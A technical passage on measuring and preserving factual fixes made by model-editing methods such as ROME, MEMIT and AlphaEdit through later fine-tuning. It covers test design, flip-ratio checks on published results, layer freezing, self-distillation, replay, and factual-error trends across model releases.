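GRACE and WISE did so badly mostly because the edited models gave the right answer and then added wrong information, which is left out when a test cuts the answer short. GRACE is also sensitive to the prompt. Adding instructions to the otherwise unchanged standard test lowered its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, while FT-M's fell only from 100% to 93.7%.

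Mixing the two tests would make a fix seem to weaken when it hadn't. For example, if a developer reported ROME's standard score before later training and its realistic score afterwards, about 30% of the edits would appear to have failed even if the training had changed nothing.

The test should also present questions in the format that users' questions will have. An assistant is trained to use a particular chat format, with markers that show where each turn begins and often a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer). A base model may not have been trained on that format. When a developer fixes a base model and then turns it into an assistant, the fairest approach is to give all four checkpoints plain prompts, and then give checkpoints 3 and 4 the same questions again in the chat format. The plain prompts show what training changed, and the chat prompts show how much the fix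 helps in the product.

### Grading wrong answers and refusals

A simple right-or-wrong score hides differences that matter for repair. Each answer should go into one of five groups:

- the intended answer, with nothing false added
- the old error
- a different wrong answer
- a refusal or an expression of ignorance
- broken text, or no answer at all

Cheng and colleagues found that when a model loses an edit, it often gives a more common word of the same kind instead of returning to its original answer. One edit made the model say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London". A test that only checks whether Philadelphia is more probable than Paris could still count this as a success.

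When the assistant refuses to answer, the developer should ask a follow-up question. If it says it isn't sure what Australia's capital is, the developer can ask for its best guess or offer Canberra and Sydney as options. A correct reply suggests that the fix is still there and that training has made the model more cautious. The unfixed copy should get the same follow-up, since a model guessing between two options will be right about half the time. Refusals should still count as failures in the main score if users were supposed to get an answer.

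If another model grades the answers, its input should not identify which checkpoint produced each one, and a person should check a sample of its grades from every group.

### The flip ratio and a check on published figures

Two numbers describe what happened between checkpoints 2 and 4. The edit flip ratio, f, is the share of successful fixes that fail after later training. The recovery share, e, is the share of failed fixes that start to work. If A is the share that worked before the training, then A(1 − f) of all fixes worked and still do, and (1 − A)e failed and now work. Adding them gives

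success after = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)e

Since e is between 0 and 1, success after training must be between A(1 − f) and A(1 − f) + (1 − A). Anyone who knows A and f can therefore check whether a published result is possible.

Cheng and colleagues introduced the edit flip ratio. Their published results for 10,000 edits include both this ratio and the efficacy scores for GPT-J.

| Dataset, editor and later training | Efficacy before (%) | Flip ratio (%) | Possible efficacy after (%) | Reported efficacy after (%) |
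|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, MEMIT, LoRA | 96.63 | 15.60 | 81.6–84.9 | 66.52 |
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit, DoRA | 89.81 | 0.00 | 89.8–100 | 23.64 |
| CounterFact, MEMIT, LoRA | 99.10 | 22.39 | 76.9–77.8 | 94.34 |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit, LoRA | 98.87 | 3.49 | 95.4–96.5 | 99.16 |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit, DoRA | 98.87 | 0.46 | 98.4–99.5 | 82.00 |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit, full fine-tuning | 98.87 | 18.18 | 80.9–82.0 | 95.85 |

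None of the reported results is possible if both measures use the same definition of success. The paper notes that some flip ratios on CounterFact exceed the drop in efficacy, and suggests that failed edits which later started to work made up the difference. But only 0.9% of the MEMIT edits on CounterFact had failed, so recoveries could explain at most 0.9 percentage points of a gap of more than 17. The paper's text defines the flip ratio as a share of successful edits, while its formula divides by all edits, but this changes the ranges by less than one point.

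On ZsRE, the mismatch is probably because the flip ratio and efficacy define success differently. The flip ratio counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the original one. According to the paper, ZsRE efficacy requires the new answer to be the most probable of all, so efficacy could drop a lot even if few edits flip. Efficacy may also include partial credit, since the share of 100 edits that succeed must be a whole percentage, but the paper reports 99.07% before LoRA and 88.79% after it. If it does, the identity above doesn't apply to efficacy.

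That explanation doesn't work for CounterFact, where the paper defines success the same way for both measures. With 100 MEMIT edits, it reports 100% efficacy both before and after LoRA but a flip ratio of 3%, which would mean three edits failed while all 100 worked. The researchers may have used a stricter test for the flip ratio than the one they describe. Some columns may also be in the wrong order. In the three AlphaEdit results on CounterFact, each reported efficacy is consistent with the flip ratio in a different column, so reordering the ratios would resolve all three discrepancies, but no reordering would resolve those in the MEMIT results. Settling the question would require the scoring code and the results for individual edits.

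The efficacy scores still support the paper's finding that edits decay, but the flip ratios are a poor basis for predicting how many fixes a developer will lose. For example, if ZsRE efficacy after LoRA were simply the share of edits that succeeded, at least 31% of the working MEMIT edits would have failed, about twice the published flip ratio.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer tries to fix a model's wrong answers to 500 questions. The fixed model answers 450 correctly, then 420 after further training. The total falls by only 30 because the model loses 45 correct answers but gains 15 on questions where the fix had initially failed. An unfixed copy given the same further training goes from 0 correct answers to 60.

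The flip ratio is 45/450, or 10%, so the retention rate is 90%. The recovery share is 15/50, or 30%. With A at 0.9, the identity gives

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

which matches 420 out of 500.

To find out whether the drop could be due to chance, the developer should use a paired test, because both checkpoints answered the same questions. McNemar's test looks only at the 60 questions whose result changed. If training were equally likely to break a fix as to make a failed one work, about 30 changes would go each way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 is about 0.00013, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An approximate 95% interval for the change in the score follows from

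(15 − 45)/500 ± 1.96 × √(60 − 30²/500) / 500

which is a drop of 6 percentage points, give or take 3.

Neither result uses the unfixed copy. Before the training, the fix was responsible for 450 − 0 = 450 more right answers than the model would otherwise have given. Afterwards it was responsible for 420 − 60 = 360 more. The share of its effect that remains is

(420 − 60) / (450 − 0) = 80%

Users get 93% as many right answers as before (420/450). The retention rate, which is the share of working fixes that still give the intended answer, is 90%. The fix now makes 80% as much difference as it did, and this is the right figure for deciding whether the fix is still worth having. It may understate how much of the fix survives in the weights, because some fixes may be intact on questions that the unfixed copy has also learned to answer.

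The developer can estimate the uncertainty in the 80% by recalculating the share several thousand times, each time using 500 questions drawn at random from the list, with repeats allowed. The middle 95% of the results would run from roughly 76% to 84%, depending on which questions the two copies get right.

These calculations describe only two training runs. Another run with a different random order of examples might break different fixes, or more of them. A developer who wants to know what a training recipe usually does has to repeat both runs.

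### When no fix appears to fail

Suppose all 300 working fixes in a sample still work after training. If the true flip ratio is f, the probability of seeing no losses is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a flip ratio above about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of fixes tested. The test can't rule out 0.5%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would show no losses 22% of the time. If the developer had repaired 10,000 facts, a ratio of 1% would still mean 100 returning errors. Ruling out a ratio above 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 fixes and finding no losses.

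The sample must be random, and the fixes must be independent of one another. Three wordings of each of 100 facts make 300 questions, but the three wordings of a fact will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 300 questions count as only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 3%. Hundreds of fixes may also succeed or fail together if they concern one subject or came from one batch of edits.

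### Finding which step failed

Once the answers show that a fix has failed, the developer can remeasure the enrichment and extraction scores from the record on all four checkpoints. The table shows how to interpret the two scores together.

| Right answer at the subject | Attention at the last position | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| No longer ranks high | Favours the old error or neither | Enrichment |
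| Still ranks high | Favours the old error | Extraction |
| Still ranks high | Still favours the right answer | Later layers, or a learned habit such as refusing |

These readings only suggest a cause, because later training can change both the internal vectors and the final scoring step that the logit lens relies on. If the readings have shifted just as much in checkpoint 3, on facts that both copies answer correctly, the shift may have nothing to do with the fix.

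Patching is a stronger test. The developer runs the failed question through checkpoint 2, saves the vector at the subject's last token just above the edited layers, and copies it into the same place in checkpoint 4. If the right answer returns, the later layers can still use the fix, and the damage is at or before that point. If it doesn't, the problem is probably in the later layers. Du and colleagues successfully used similar patching, though not in repaired models.

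When the fix was an edit to a known matrix, a more direct measurement is possible. Let E be the matrix that the edit added, k the subject's key in checkpoint 2, and k′ its key in checkpoint 4. Then

r = (Ek) · (Ek′) / ‖Ek‖²

is the share of the original correction that the edit would still produce if its weights were untouched. For a ROME edit, it equals the factor s used earlier for a shifted key. If W₃ and W₄ are the edited matrix in checkpoints 3 and 4, with any adapters merged in, then

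R = (Ek) · ((W₄ − W₃)k′) / ‖Ek‖²

estimates how much of the correction remains after changes to the weights as well. If r is close to 1 and R is 0.4, training has mostly overwritten the edit. If both are 0.4, the edit is probably still in place but no longer recognises its subject. These two ratios follow from the editing formulas and are a suggestion, not an established test. They also assume that the two training runs would have changed the matrix in much the same way without the edit, which is more plausible after short training than after long training.

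How far an edit moves a model's internal vectors may give early warning of whether it will survive fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues compared 20 edits that survived with 20 that did not, and in all three models they tested, the edits that failed had moved the vectors less. This is a reason to closely watch the edits that move the vectors least, but the sample is too small to set a threshold.

### Old answers beneath an edit

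An edit can work perfectly and still leave the old answer in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for old answers after ROME and MEMIT edits of facts from CounterFact. They used a mask that sets chosen entries of the edited matrix to zero. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the new one, while removing few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to the unedited model's.

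Researchers trained one mask on many edits at once, then applied it to edits left out of its training. The mask reversed most of these, though it should have failed on them if each edit had depended on different weights. Before masking, the original answer was more probable than the edited one in at most 7.2% of cases.

| Editor and model | Weights removed from the edited layer (%) | Original answer preferred, unseen edits (%) | Same top prediction as the unedited model (%) |
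|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Holmov and colleagues then measured each layer's contribution to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited MLP's contribution about 35 times as large as normal. Attention in later layers responded strongly to it, while the MLPs there behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask removed this response and left the later MLPs mostly unchanged. The researchers conclude that the edits override the old fact without erasing it. When they kept the mask active while making new edits with ROME, the success rate of those edits dropped from 98% to 38%, so ROME could not easily make the change another way.

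The evidence for Llama is weaker than it looks in the table. On average, the unedited model gave the original answers a probability of only about 0.00002, and the edited model gave the new answers about 0.0002. When the mask "restores" an original answer, it may only be making one very unlikely next word more probable than another. The match with the unedited model's top prediction is better evidence. The unseen edits also came from the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask might do worse on other kinds of facts.

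If these results carry over to edits that correct real errors, a model edited with ROME or MEMIT to answer "Canberra" still contains the original wrong answer, "Sydney", and later training could bring it back by weakening the signal from the edited layer. A developer can check for this by recording the probability and rank of both answers. If the right answer still ranks first but the gap in probability is shrinking, the fix is weakening before users can see any change.

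Holmov and colleagues did not train their edited models further, so they did not test the reverse case, in which the correction is the hidden answer. If the later training used an adapter, the developer can remove it and see whether the correction returns. Otherwise, the developer can apply the retraining test from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* to checkpoints 3 and 4, using half of the lost corrections for retraining and half for testing. If checkpoint 4 recovers many more of the test half than checkpoint 3 does, it probably still held those corrections. If both recover equally few, the corrections may be gone, or the retraining may have failed to recover them. As a second test, the developer can retrain both checkpoints on the test half and compare how quickly they learn it, since a fact that has left a trace in the weights should take fewer steps to relearn.

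## Training again without losing the fix

A developer who controls the later training and still has the list of repaired facts can try to protect those facts during it. Researchers have tested one kind of protection on edits, freezing some of the model's layers. Most of the evidence for other kinds comes from facts that models learned through ordinary training.

### Freezing layers

In full fine-tuning, the developer can freeze the edited layers so that their weights don't change. With LoRA or DoRA, leaving those layers without an adapter is enough.

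Either way, the edit stays in the weights, but it may stop working. Changes to the layers below it can shift the subject's key, and the edited matrix then adds less of the correction. Freezing everything from the token vectors up to and including the edited layers prevents this. The same prompt then produces the same vectors up to that point, so the edit contributes exactly what it did before, and training can only change how the layers above use it. GPT-2 and some other models use one matrix both to look up tokens and to score the final vector, and in those models that matrix has to stay frozen too.

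Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. (The paper appears to be another version of *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning*, so the two should not count as separate evidence.) They picked 50 facts the model knew well and replaced each with a false one, using either ROME or fine-tuning of a single MLP matrix. They made one edit at a time and then trained the edited model further. They also tracked 100 unedited facts.

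In their first experiment, Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers above a threshold of 10, 20, 30 or 40. More edits survived as the threshold rose. When they trained only the layers above 40, the model retained edits as well as unedited facts, whose retention was around 80% in the study's main tests. In the second experiment, they edited layer 10 and then trained only a window of five layers. The fewest edits survived when the window was centred on layer 10, while its position made little difference to unedited facts. Wen and Zhang suggest that an ordinary fact is spread over many layers, while an edit sits mostly in the layer that received it.

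They trained each model until it reached the same standard on the new data. A model with most of its layers frozen learns more slowly, so it might otherwise keep its edits simply by learning less. Reaching the same standard took more passes through the data. The sample was only 50 facts, so a retention rate of 80% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

Freezing every layer up to and including the edited ones also suits some fixes better than others. A MEMIT edit in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, counting from 0, leaves 19 higher layers to train. Elsewhere in their study, Wen and Zhang used the editing method MALMEN on the last six layers of GPT-2 XL, where freezing would leave nothing to train. The MHM repair by Yu and colleagues acts on the outputs of layers 20 to 25 in Llama-2 and can change any layer below them, so freezing would leave only six or seven of the model's 32 layers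 to train.

### An apparent conflict over Llama-2

Cheng and colleagues concluded the opposite from a test on Llama-2, where training only the unedited layers seemed to destroy more edits than training every layer. But their comparison appears to contain figures from the wrong model.

Researchers used AlphaEdit to insert false facts into layers 4 to 8, then trained the model with DoRA on 170,000 common-sense questions. After 100 edits, they report an efficacy of 98% when they trained all layers and 72% when they trained only the unedited ones. But elsewhere they list 98% for GPT-2 XL and 61% for Llama-2.

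The match is too extensive to be a coincidence. All 15 scores in the comparison for the unedited model, the edited model and the model with all layers trained are identical to GPT-2 XL scores elsewhere in the paper. These include the 20% and 35% given earlier for unedited Llama-2, whose scores in the main results are 11.4% and 41.6%. The column for 100 edits before any later training matches GPT-2 XL's scores after LoRA. The scores for the two partly trained models look like real Llama-2 results, since their specificity is close to Llama-2's in the main results. The scores on the new tasks also look real, since they reach about 80% with all layers trained, whereas GPT-2 XL never averaged above 40%.

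The table puts the disputed row beside the one from the main Llama-2 results.

| Layers trained | Efficacy, 100 edits (%) | Paraphrases, 100 edits (%) | Efficacy, 1,000 edits (%) | Paraphrases, 1,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as printed in the comparison | 98.0 | 93.0 | 90.6 | 77.0 |
| All, from the main Llama-2 results | 61.0 | 49.5 | 56.9 | 42.9 |
| Unedited layers only | 72.0 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 54.4 |
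| Edited layers only | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.8 | 61.0 |

With the second row as the baseline, training only the unedited layers lost fewer edits than training all layers, so the result no longer conflicts with Wen and Zhang. Chance could explain the small gain in efficacy at either number of edits. The gain on paraphrases is larger, and with 1,000 edits the choice of facts is unlikely to explain it.

The same figures appear in two versions of the paper, and only the code or the original results could confirm the mistake. The text of one version, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, is also inconsistent. Cheng and colleagues write in the abstract that training the unedited layers damages more edits than full fine-tuning does, but in the introduction they write that it helps preserve them.

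Even with the corrected baseline, the test gives only weak support for freezing the edited layers in particular. Training only the edited layers also lost fewer edits than training everything, and it did best on paraphrases. The benefit may come from training fewer layers, regardless of which ones. Training only the edited layers also taught the model less. Averaged over the eight common-sense tasks that Cheng and colleagues used to test the new learning, the model with 100 edits scored 80% after training all layers, 79% after training the unedited ones and 68% after training the edited ones.

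A second test, on GPT-J, doesn't have the mismatch in its edit scores. Cheng and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 ZsRE edits in layers 3 to 8. Efficacy dropped from 99.1% to 89.9% when they trained all layers, to 86.4% when they trained only the unedited layers, and to 95.8% when they trained only the edited layers. In a similar test with CounterFact edits, efficacy stayed at 100% whichever layers they trained. So in GPT-J, leaving the edited layers untrained didn't help preserve the edits.

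But the model that kept most of its ZsRE edits had also learned the least. Its scores on the eight tasks average 41%, compared with 67% for the model with all layers trained. (The averages printed for GPT-J are copies of the Llama-2 ones, so these come from the individual task scores.) Unlike Wen and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues did not train their models to a common standard. They also trained the layers below the edit in the unedited-layers run, which could have shifted the keys. Wen and Zhang's threshold runs avoided that. Neither group measured the keys, so a shift in them is only a possible explanation.

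The stricter version, which freezes everything up to and including the edit, is therefore the most sensible one to try for an edit in the early layers. The developer should compare it with an ordinary run that reaches the same score on the new task.

Training with adapters freezes all the original weights, but this does not reliably preserve earlier edits. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits from ZsRE, LoRA cut the edits' efficacy in GPT-J from 89.8% to 50.0%, while full fine-tuning cut it only to 74.6%. In Llama-2, full fine-tuning did more damage, cutting efficacy from 84.3% to 24.4%, while LoRA cut it to 46.0%.

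### Training only the attention weights

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, froze components rather than layers. They looked at questions that a model answered correctly before SFT and incorrectly afterwards. This is the same failure that a developer with a working fix wants to avoid, although they did not study edits.

They asked the model each question about a Wikipedia fact several times, with different solved examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right. They then trained the model on the true answers to 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Larger Qwen and Llama models followed the same pattern.

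| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned (%) | Known facts in the training data, correct (%) | Other known facts, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| MLPs only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | not applicable | 99.9 | 95.8 |

When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, the model learned how to answer in the required format, picked up almost no new facts and kept most of its old ones. Training only the MLPs was no better than training everything.

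This looks promising for edits made with ROME or MEMIT, because it freezes all the MLPs, including the edited matrices. It looks less promising for a fix like MHM, which works partly through attention. An edit could still fail if changes to attention in the lower layers shift the keys, or if the heads that extract the answer change. The result is a little surprising for a Qwen model, since Choe and colleagues found that early attention contributes more than the MLPs to recall in that family. It is not known whether the result extends to edited facts.

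The method is useful only when the new training is meant to teach a task or a style. It would defeat the purpose of training on new company policies or recent events.

### Holding the model to its earlier predictions

If the model does have to learn new facts, the developer can penalise changes in its predictions instead of freezing its weights. In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model serves as a teacher, and the loss becomes

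L = T + λD

where T is the ordinary SFT loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty D. At each token of the training examples, D compares the two models' predictions:

D = τ² × average of KL(softmax(z₀/τ) ‖ softmax(z/τ))

Here z₀ and z are the scores that the teacher and the model in training assign to every possible next token, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier. Setting τ below 1 concentrates the comparison on each model's most probable tokens.

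Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learned the question format, and froze that version as the teacher. They then trained on the full mixture with λ at 1 and τ at 0.5. The model learned the unknown facts almost as well as under ordinary SFT, finishing less than 1.5 percentage points behind. Its accuracy on the other known facts ended at 91%, about 2 points below its peak, compared with a drop of about 15 points under ordinary SFT.

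They also tried LoRA and several penalties on the weights. One penalty, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes most heavily in the weights that matter most for known facts. All of these methods left accuracy on the other known facts between 78% and 84%. Holding the model's predictions steady seems to work better than restricting changes to its weights.

In a more realistic test, they trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with responses. They then measured how well it had learned to follow instructions using AlpacaEval, in which another model judges the responses.

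| Training | Responses preferred on AlpacaEval (%) | Known facts correct at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Kaplan and colleagues report that ordinary SFT lost 7.4 points, measured from the highest accuracy any run reached. Measured from the untrained model, the loss was about 2.5 points. The two columns also come from different points in training, with the AlpacaEval score taken after the fourth pass through the data and the factual score at the end. Both protective methods still rank above ordinary SFT, though attention-only training scored about three points lower on AlpacaEval.

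To use self-distillation on a repaired model, the developer has to make the teacher from the repaired checkpoint. A teacher made from the unrepaired one would pull the model back towards the old errors, just as the wrong reference model can in DPO. The penalty applies only to examples in the training data, but in Kaplan and colleagues' controlled test it also protected facts outside those data, perhaps because the training questions covered the same relations. The protection may be weaker if, for example, the new data are about customer service and the fixes are about geography. Adding the repaired questions to the training data would apply the penalty to them directly.

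The main drawback is that the teacher also has to process every training example, which adds roughly a third to the computation in each training step unless the developer stores the teacher's predictions in advance. No experiment has yet shown whether the method preserves an edit to one or two layers.

### Choosing what the new data teach

In their last control, Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown facts and trained all of the model's weights. The model still kept 95.8% of the other known facts, which shows that the damage came from learning new facts rather than from SFT itself. This confirmed a finding by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who introduced the test for sorting facts into known and unknown and found that SFT on new facts made models hallucinate more.

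The kind of new fact mattered more than the number. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on invented facts about places and varied the places' names. When the names resembled real place names, such as "Bergadena", the model started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and the damage grew sharply as they added more facts. The model forgot almost nothing when the names were random codes, even after a million new facts. This suggests that new data about other countries is more likely to undo a fix for Australia's capital than the same amount of new data about, say, product codes.

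A developer can act on this by testing the fixed checkpoint on the facts in the new training data and dropping those it never gets right. If the data consists of instructions and responses, the developer first has to identify the facts in it, as Kaplan and colleagues did for Alpaca using a large model. The test should use the fixed checkpoint because the unfixed one would fail on the repaired facts, and the filter would remove them.

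Cheng and colleagues provide a little direct evidence on edits. They repeated some of their tests with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, in place of the common-sense questions. In three of the four comparisons whose figures agree with the paper's main results, efficacy ended 5 to 14 points lower after training on HotpotQA. In the fourth it was practically unchanged. They caution that they had not tuned the training settings for HotpotQA, which could also explain the difference.

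Filtering the training data is unlikely to be enough to preserve edits. Wen and Zhang left out any text related to the edits in their tests, but ROME edits still survived less well than unedited facts. This happened even when the model was trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a task that teaches it hardly any facts.

Stopping early might help, but the window can be short. In Kaplan and colleagues' controlled test, accuracy on the other known facts peaked within the first two passes through the data, before the model had learned many of the new facts. In one example from Wen and Zhang, a ROME edit made GPT-2 XL name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. During later training on ordinary web text, the probability of "Apple" fell from 99.2% to 29.7% within 0.4 of a pass, and by 0.8 of a pass "Intel" had overtaken it. A developer who checked only at the end of each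 pass would have missed when this edit failed.

### Rehearsing the repaired facts

The most direct protection is to mix the repaired questions and their right answers into the new training data, which is called replay. There appears to be no published experiment that tests replay on edits during unrelated training. *EtCon* comes closest, because it used reinforcement learning to reward the edited answers, but it trained on nothing else.

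Kaplan and colleagues' table provides good indirect evidence. Before training, the model answered questions about two sets of facts equally reliably. Afterward, it answered 99.0% correctly on the set in the training data and 78.0% on the other. The sets came from different splits of the dataset, but that is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap.

In the same comparison, rehearsing 8,000 known facts did not preserve the others. A developer therefore can't expect a sample of the fixes to protect the whole list, and should include every fix. This usually adds little to the training set. For example, 500 fixes in four wordings each add 2,000 examples, or 2% of a training set of 100,000. Several wordings are needed because a model trained on only one may learn to repeat it without being able to answer the question in any other form. In preference training, the developer can instead add pairs in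 which the corrected answer is preferred to the old error.

If later training replays the fixed facts, a correct answer afterwards could mean that the original fix survived, or that the model lost it and learned it again. The difference won't matter to users, but it may matter to the developer, because an unfixed copy trained on the same mixture could do just as well. In that case, the developer could have skipped the edit and just put the facts in the training data. Making the fix first may still protect the model's other knowledge. The facts are new to the unfixed copy, and learning new facts damaged other knowledge in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, whereas the fixed copy can already answer them. Comparing the two copies on facts that neither was trained on would show whether fixing first helps.

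Anyone who downloads the model can use replay only if the developer publishes the list of fixes with it. Freezing also depends on the developer, who must disclose which layers were edited.

### Making the fix in many wordings

A developer who doesn't control the later training can still try to make the fix more durable beforehand. Wen and Zhang suggest that edits are fragile partly because they often rely on a single wording, whereas pretraining data state a fact in many ways. If they are right, making the fix with many paraphrases should help it last. One of their results fits this explanation. Among the methods they compared, ROME and MEMIT kept the fewest edits when the later data were web text, film reviews or instructions, but ROME kept the most when the data were short factual statements like those used for editing.

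How much paraphrases can help depends on the editing method. An attention head can draw only on earlier positions, so ROME's key at the subject's last token depends only on the text up to that point. "Australia has its capital in" and "Australia is governed from" produce the same key. Adding paraphrases like these would lead ROME to a value that works for more questions, but the key would match the subject in more contexts only if the text before the subject also varied. Fixes based on fine-tuning, such as MHM, do not have this restriction and could gain more. The paraphrases take little effort to write, since another model can generate them, but someone has to check that the meaning of the question has not changed.

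### Proposals without a test on fixes

Two further ideas follow from the way edits work. The first is to penalise changes in the model's internal vectors for the repaired questions:

L = T + γ Σ ‖h′ − h‖²

where h is the vector at the subject's last token just above the edited layers in the fixed checkpoint, h′ is the same vector during training, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. This would guard against shifted keys and overwritten weights together. It requires running the repaired questions during training, so it costs about as much as replay, and replay also trains the layers that turn the vector into an answer. Kaplan and colleagues report that self-distillation reduced this kind of drift for facts outside the training data, which suggests that the drift matters but doesn't show that penalising it directly would work.

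The second idea is to keep later changes to the edited matrix orthogonal to the edit. This can mean two things. One is to make fine-tuning shift the model's internal vectors in a direction orthogonal to the shift that editing causes. Cheng and colleagues found that the two shifts are already nearly orthogonal. Their average similarity was between 0.02 and 0.15 in the three models tested, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means the same direction. The edits decayed anyway, so enforcing orthogonality between the shifts would probably achieve little.

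The more useful condition concerns the keys. If later training adds a matrix D to the edited matrix, the output for a repaired fact's key k changes by Dk. With all the repaired keys as the columns of K, the developer can replace D after each training step with

D(I − K(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. The change to the output is then zero for every repaired key. AlphaEdit uses the same idea to protect old facts from an edit, and here it would protect the edit from later training. In GPT-J, the edited matrix takes an input of 16,384 numbers, so protecting 1,000 fixes would block at most 6% of the directions in which training could change it. Freezing the matrix blocks all of them. But the protection holds only for the keys as they were when the developer recorded them, so the layers below the edit would still have to stay frozen, or the developer would have to keep recomputing K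 as they change.

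## Which release stages need a new check and when to redo the fix

Protective training makes fixes less likely to be lost, but a developer still has to decide when to check for losses and how to respond. There seems to be no established procedure for factual fixes. The procedure proposed below draws on the evidence about edits and on what AI companies publish about errors in successive versions of their models.

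### Factual errors from one release to the next

A new model can make more factual errors than the one before it. In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a report on their safety tests. This report, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), compares the two models with the older o1 on PersonQA, which asks for public facts about people, and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions.

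| Test and result | o1 (%) | o3 (%) | o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| SimpleQA, correct | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44 | 51 | 79 |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models know less. It noted that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, and wrote that the cause needed more research. The correct and hallucinated shares never add up to more than 100%, so both are probably shares of all questions, with the rest unanswered. If so, o1 left 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. Wrong answers also rose as a share of the questions answered, from 25% to 36%. Because o3 answered more questions correctly, its higher hallucination rate is not enough by itself to show that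 it knew less than o1.

Error rates have both risen and fallen across later OpenAI models. According to Aigazine, the share of incorrect claims in OpenAI's tests was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests differ from PersonQA, so the figures don't form a single trend.

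A small update can also make a model less accurate. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The 29 October 2026 version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though lower rates than GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed these error rates only in a chart. Luna's score also dropped from 50.4 to 48.2 on HealthBench, a set of health questions, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on its harder version. OpenAI adjusts these scores for answer length, so shorter answers alone are unlikely to explain the drops.

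Anthropic found a pattern like o3's in Claude Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 but had a few minor regressions in other behaviour.

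Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that an outside tester, Artificial Analysis, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on the AA-Omniscience index. The model scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The index combines knowledge and hallucination in one number, so ranking first doesn't prove the headline's suggestion that the model hallucinates least.

No developer appears to publish re-tests of named factual fixes from one version to the next, and these overall scores can't show whether a particular fix held. OpenAI comes closest by taking ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged an earlier model's factual error, then measuring whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat flagged errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the 7 October update,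 lists the same test.

OpenAI does not identify which of these errors it had tried to fix. It also chose the conversations because an earlier model had failed on them, so a new model could do better partly by chance. To test whether its fixes last, OpenAI would have to mark the errors it corrected in each version and report how many came back in the next. It already does something similar for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, by re-testing new models on those found in earlier rounds.

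### Fixing before or after tuning

A developer can fix the base model before tuning it or fix the finished assistant. A fix made after tuning avoids the decay that tuning causes, but it changes a model whose refusals and tone the developer has already tuned. Edits can also have wide side effects, as AlphaEdit's did in the *EtCon* tests, so the developer needs to re-test refusals, safety and general ability after a late fix.

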